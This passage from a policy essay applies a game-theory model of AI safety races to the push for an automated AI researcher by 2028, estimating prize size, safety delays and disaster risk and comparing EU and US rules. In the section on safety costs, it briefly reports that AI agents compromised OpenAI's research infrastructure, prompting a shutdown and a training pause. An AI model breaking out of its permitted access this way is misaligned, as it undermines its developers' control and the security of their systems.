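The results above suggest that it is risky to use language models as substitutes for developers, even though a researcher can run thousands of races with them in an afternoon and can't ask the heads of AI companies to play even one. Changing the model or the description of the company can be enough to shift play from mostly safe to mostly unsafe. When the prompt gave the company's executive a risk-seeking character instead of a cautious one, unsafe play rose by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk made no detectable difference. A researcher could therefore unintentionally determine a simulation's result by how they word the prompt.

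Language models also differ from human players in other games. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with nine open models and studied the one that best matched the human average more closely. It reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off, but on a regular grid its players varied less than half as much as people did, and they responded differently to their neighbours. Making a fifth of the players choose at random improved parts of the match but did not correct those responses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds that, in simple games, Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks its opponent's likely behaviour in a more sophisticated way than people do.

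Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accept simulated participants for exploring ideas and improving the design of an experiment. They argue that a resemblance to human results in one setting can't justify firm conclusions about people in another. They cite a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that weren't significant in people. That kind of error would matter here, because the main preregistered finding about people was that an effect was absent. A researcher who had tested only Gemini 3 Flash would have seen unsafe play fall from 72 to 54 per cent between the two higher risk levels, and might have concluded that greater danger makes developers careful.

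Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine model answers with a smaller sample of human answers, which are used to correct the models' errors. To apply this method to AI developers, a researcher would need a sample of people who make decisions about AI development. The participants in the human experiment were 28 years old on average and played for a few pounds, so they too were stand-ins for developers. They may react to a rival much as an executive does, but they had no investors, colleagues or safety staff to answer to, and the most they could lose was a small bonus.

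## Applying the model to a real AI race

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal is a workable test case for the model because it has a date and other companies would presumably like to reach it first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes a system that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Market income is the only model input with good published figures. Most of the others are little better than guesses, though some of them hardly affect the conclusion.

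### The length of the race

The end of March 2028 is about 16 months away. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave this date in autumn 2025, when he also predicted a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026. By its own measurements, OpenAI met the September date. This is some reason to take the 2028 date seriously, although OpenAI also designed the test. The system can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed someone to step in at least once. A delay of several years wouldn't be surprising.

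OpenAI's date reflects the company's actual mixture of caution and haste, so it is not quite W, the time a fully safe developer would need. The choice of goal matters even more. In a 2023 summary of his research, *Evolutionary game theory: the mathematics of evolution and collective behaviours*, Han expected that an AI able to do everything people do would probably take very long to build. Applying the model to that goal means analysing a different race from the one to an automated researcher.

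### The prize and the market

Company revenues are the natural evidence for b, the market income per round. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they earn roughly $131 billion a year. The whole market is larger because Google and others sell similar products.

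Even these figures are uncertain. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected a figure that had been about 40 per cent too high. Revenue also changes quickly, while the model holds b constant. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

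At today's rate, the two companies would take in about $175 billion over 16 months. If their revenue doubled every year, the total would be about $287 billion. The race is short if the prize is far larger than these totals.

Nobody publishes an estimate of the prize, B, which is the extra gain from coming first. Anthropic's spending plans give a hint. It has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. That is about eleven times its annual revenue, so it must expect to earn a great deal. But not all of those earnings would count towards B, because Anthropic would need much of that capacity to serve its customers even if it came second.

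The size of that gain depends on how long a lead lasts. If the winner could use its automated researchers to stay ahead permanently, B might be worth trillions of dollars. If rivals instead caught up within three months, and the winner took all of the two companies' sales until then, B would be only about $33 billion.

The cost of safe work, c, also matters when the prize is small. With the 2020 paper's usual numbers, a safe developer spends half of its sales on safety, which for OpenAI would be $25 billion a year. That seems far too high, although no developer publishes a comparable figure. The next table assumes a tenth of sales instead, along with two developers, a speed advantage of 1.5, a detection probability of 0.1 and $175 billion of market income during the race. The thresholds follow from the published formulas, but the paper does not apply them to real companies.

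| Prize | Collective threshold | Selection threshold, Conditionally Safe | Selection threshold, Always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| $100 billion | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| $1 trillion | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $10 trillion | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Once the prize reaches $1 trillion, making it larger hardly changes the thresholds, and the simple short-race formulas are accurate enough. A smaller prize lowers both ends of the dilemma zone, so a mandate starts to help developers at a lower level of risk. A later finish has a similar effect. If the race for a $1 trillion prize took five years at today's revenue, the dilemma zone would begin at a risk of 0.26 instead of 0.31.

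None of these cases falls in the reversed dilemma, where the model implies that risk should be promoted. For that, the prize would have to be below about $7 billion, or about $47 billion with the paper's higher safety cost. The race with a three-month lead would fall below the higher limit. Calling frontier AI a long race therefore requires arguing that coming first is worth very little and that safety is very expensive, since a distant finishing date is not enough.

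### What safe work costs in time

A good measurement of s would compare two similar projects, one with full safety work and one without. No developer has published such a comparison, and the closest thing to one is OpenAI's account of its summer.

On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A rival that skipped such a pause would need about 67 weeks for a race that took OpenAI 69, so s is about 1.03. This is a lower bound because safe work also includes routine testing and monitoring, and some of OpenAI's research stayed paused for longer.

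On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and it restricted work on that model further. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. A safety restriction evidently doesn't leave the chips idle, so it may not cost much money. It could still cause a long delay, because the work that continued was on other models, and Astra may have been the one that mattered for the race.

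If full safety work makes a project a tenth longer, s is 1.1, and if it doubles the length, s is 2. At s = 3, a careful company would need three years to do what a careless one does in one. No published work rules out a value of 3, but it seems extreme for a company that already does some safety work.

### The developer's risk and the public's

The best evidence about the disaster risk, p_r, would be a record of AI companies ruined by their own shortcuts, but hardly any such record exists. OpenAI lost two weeks of some of its training in its July incident, which is much less than the total loss in the model.

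The absence of ruined companies is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that five developers had each worked for four years without being ruined. By the usual 95 per cent standard, that record would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 14 per cent, or 18 per cent over 16 months. It may also understate p_r, because those developers would presumably have done some safety work and a system that can do AI research may be more dangerous than its predecessors. It is therefore hard to rule out any value of p_r between 1 and 50 per cent.

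The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing, which lists what the company thinks could harm its investors, is 93 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that it has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the corresponding section of Meta's filing. The length doesn't help estimate p_r, because companies write such sections to warn investors and seldom attach probabilities. Many of the risks are also unrelated to cutting corners, such as those involving the Pentagon and the chief executive's reputation, which Nolan (2026) mentions in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

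The same filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is mainly a risk to the public, and the model's p_r doesn't measure it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives the public little information about the risks they face, and he proposes a second prospectus for them. A regulator would need the existing filing to predict what developers will do and the public prospectus to decide what they ought to do.

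Surveys of experts usually ask about the risk to the public, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction. An answer of 5 per cent cannot be used directly as p_r = 0.05, because the expert is considering all developers together, perhaps over many decades, and assumes that they take some precautions. p_r is the risk to one developer that takes no precautions in one race. This risk can also differ from the public's, because a company can go bankrupt after a scandal that injures nobody, or stay profitable while its product does widespread harm.

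Extinction would of course ruin the developer as well, but like any catastrophe that careful rivals share, it does little to deter shortcuts.

### Detection and the number of competitors

Estimating p_fo requires knowing how often developers work unsafely, for which there is no data, and how often customers find out, for which the data is incomplete. The model's penalty, a full round without sales, also looks too harsh for this industry. OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion in late August, a month after its incident, and about $50 billion by early October. It then stayed flat until the end of November, which could have many causes, but customers clearly didn't all leave. These problems matter little in a short race, where this kind of detection hardly affects the thresholds.

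OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. Such a rule would help a regulator estimate W more than p_fo, because it would show how close each company is to the goal but not whether it skipped its tests.

To set N, one has to decide which companies could realistically finish first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make three, and adding xAI, Meta and the leading Chinese developers could bring the number to about ten. This range is narrower than the ranges for the other inputs, but it matters a good deal because each extra competitor raises the selection threshold.

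Regulation could reduce N, the number of developers. Han and colleagues cite a concern that heavy rules make life harder for start-ups and leave a few large companies in control. In the model, having fewer developers would be an advantage. With s at 1.5, cutting the field from five developers to two lowers the risk at which safe work spreads unaided from 0.94 to 0.78. The model leaves out the higher prices or lost ideas that might result.

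### How the verdict moves

In a short race, the collective threshold, 1 − 1/s, is the share of a safe developer's time that unsafe work would save. If cutting corners saves a quarter of the time, a safety mandate raises developer welfare only when p_r is above a quarter. The table applies this to a race that takes a safe developer 16 months.

| Speed of unsafe work (s) | Time saved | Dilemma zone, two developers | Dilemma zone, five developers |
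|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.5 months | 0.09 to 0.70 | 0.09 to 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 months | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| 3 | 10.7 months | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |

In the model, a mandate is advisable at a disaster risk of 0.2 when s is 1.1, but inadvisable when s is 1.5 or 3. At a risk of 0.5, it is also advisable when s is 1.5. At a risk of 0.75 with two developers, a mandate helps when s is 1.5 or 3, but when s is 1.1 developers work safely without one. With five developers at the same risk, it helps for all three values of s.

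Safe work spreads on its own in a short race only if the risk of disaster is above two thirds, so a risk between 1 and 50 per cent is too low. Within that range, s and p_r are still too uncertain to tell whether a mandate would help developers or harm them. The prize, market income and detection matter much less, as does the finishing date if a win is worth at least $1 trillion. Regulators who can study only a few of the inputs should study how much time safety work takes and how often shortcuts ruin a company.

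If OpenAI's two-week pause were typical of the total delay, unsafe work would save only 3 per cent of the time. A mandate would then raise developer welfare whenever the disaster risk is between 0.03 and about 0.68 with two developers, or about 0.91 with five. In the model, a company's claim that safety work barely slows it down supports a mandate. The case against a mandate is strongest when safety work takes a long time and prevents few disasters.

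### Deciding without knowing the risk

*To Regulate or Not* gives no rule for a regulator who is unsure of p_r, but its formulas supply one for short races. Let a safe developer's half of the prize, spread over W rounds, be 1 unit. If everyone works safely, each developer earns 1, and if everyone works unsafely, each expects s(1 − p_r). Suppose that developers would otherwise work unsafely and that enforcement costs nothing. A mandate then changes their average payoff by

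1 − s(1 − p_r) = 1 − s + s·p_r.

As in the worked short race, only the expected risk, written E[p_r], matters. A mandate pays when

E[p_r] > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, an unnecessary mandate at a risk of 0.1 lowers developers' expected payoff from 1.35 to 1, a loss equal to 35 per cent of the safe payoff. The loss is similar, at 40 per cent, if there is no mandate when the risk is 0.6, because developers then expect 0.6 instead of 1. If these are the only possible risks, a mandate is worthwhile once the higher one is at least 47 per cent likely.

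The rule goes wrong if some of the plausible risks lie in the compliance zone. Suppose that risks of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely. The average is 0.5, which is above one third, so the rule supports a mandate. But with two developers, safe work spreads by itself at a risk of 0.9, so a mandate has no benefit. At 0.1 it causes a loss of 0.35, which makes the expected loss about 0.18. The correct method is to calculate the mandate's effect at each plausible risk, counting it as zero wherever developers would be safe anyway, and average the results.

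For frontier AI, this correction probably matters little. With five developers and s = 1.5, the compliance zone begins at 0.94, so a mandate at 0.9 brings its full gain of 0.85. The same is true with two developers if the industry is already stuck in unsafe development. In both cases, the expected effect of a mandate in this example becomes a gain of 0.25.

Enforcement is never free. If it uses up a fraction k of the safe payoff, the condition becomes

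E[p_r] > 1 − (1 − k)/s.

When k is 10 per cent and s is 1.5, the expected risk must exceed 0.40 instead of 0.33.

A regulator who is also unsure of s should average the possible speeds before calculating the threshold. If 1.1, 1.5 and 3 are equally likely, the average speed is 1.87 and the threshold is 0.46, compared with 0.33 for the middle speed. This assumes that speed and risk are unrelated. If the shortcuts that save the most time are also the most dangerous, as seems likely, the average overstates the value of unsafe work, and the threshold should be lower.

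Better information may be worth more than the mandate itself. When the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6 and s is 1.5, imposing a mandate without knowing which brings an expected gain of only 0.025. A regulator who learned the risk first, and imposed the mandate only if it was 0.6, would gain 0.20 on average, eight times as much. This is a good argument for paying for independent tests early, although in a 16-month race the results would have to arrive within weeks to be of much use.

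All these conditions count only developers' earnings per round. Including harm to the public lowers the required risk, often to a few per cent.

### The authors' advice and existing law

In February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper on how to regulate AI. Han, Pereira and colleagues write in The Conversation that the Commission acknowledged how hard it is to know which AI races will end well and which badly. In *Time-scale Differences Will Influence the Regulation Required* (2021), they argue that what regulators do should depend on the time needed to reach supremacy in a domain as well as the level of risk.

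The law that followed, the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulates AI systems according to the level of risk they pose, as the think tank ORF (2025) explains. It accounts for time only indirectly. As adopted, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold picks out the most advanced developers, who are probably also closest to any finish line, but it doesn't measure how large the prize is compared with ordinary income.

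The main American state laws use similar tests. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also focuses on large developers of the most advanced models. Neither law distinguishes between short and long races.

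How serious this omission is depends partly on the number of competitors. In the two-developer model, sorting by risk alone leads to mistakes with the riskiest technology, where the danger deters developers without any rule. But in a short race with five or more competitors, the compliance zone almost disappears, and stricter rules for riskier technology are close to the model's recommendations. Legislators also consider the risk to the public, which strengthens the case for regulating the riskiest technology. The timescale would matter most for a technology with a small prize and expensive safety work, and frontier AI doesn't seem to be one.

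The penalties fit the model less well than the categories do. In a short race, a sanction changes behaviour only if it threatens the prize. California's fine is at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about six and a half minutes. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue, or about eleven days' worth. More importantly, the European Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company that expected to lose its winning product this way would have reason to slow down.

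Because early data on the risk are scarce, Han's 2023 summary favours the voluntary pledges that Han and colleagues modelled. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that gives large model providers an easier way to comply with the AI Act, but a company that declines to sign it must still meet the Act's requirements some other way. Companies therefore can't opt out of the requirements as they could with the modelled pledges, and it is this freedom to refuse that makes the pledges harmless where speed is worth the risk.

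### Common misuses

Whether the long-race results apply depends on how the prize compares with the income earned along the way. The easiest mistake is to read W as a number of years and conclude that these results apply because advanced AI is decades away.

Another mistake is to call for regulation just because a race is short. The research team's article in The Conversation encourages this, because it advises regulating "sprints" first but leaves out the condition that the risk must be in the intermediate range. Someone who read only that article could support a mandate for a harmless product that takes two months to develop, which is the case where *To Regulate or Not* predicts the greatest loss.

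A company's stock-market value overstates B. It includes the profits from ordinary sales, which the model counts separately in b, and what investors expect the company to earn if it comes second or third. Using it as B makes the race look shorter than it is.

The most consequential misuse of the model is to quote the long-race result as a general case against safety rules. Han's wording could confuse readers, because in the 2023 summary he writes that risk-taking in long races "should be regulated for society's benefit", whereas the 2020 paper recommends promoting it under certain conditions. Those conditions are narrow. Developers must gain from cutting corners, safe work must still be the behaviour that spreads, and a disaster must do little harm to anyone outside the industry.

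These ranges are narrower still when safety costs little. With the paper's usual safety cost and detection at 0.1, developers earn more when everyone works unsafely, up to a disaster risk of 0.49. If safety costs a tenth of sales, that limit falls to 0.09. The Conditionally Safe strategy prevails above about 0.05, so the advice to promote risk applies only between about 0.05 and 0.09, where universal risk-taking would raise developers' income by at most 5 per cent. Even this small range disappears without the assumption that a developer who copies an unsafe rival escapes the disaster.
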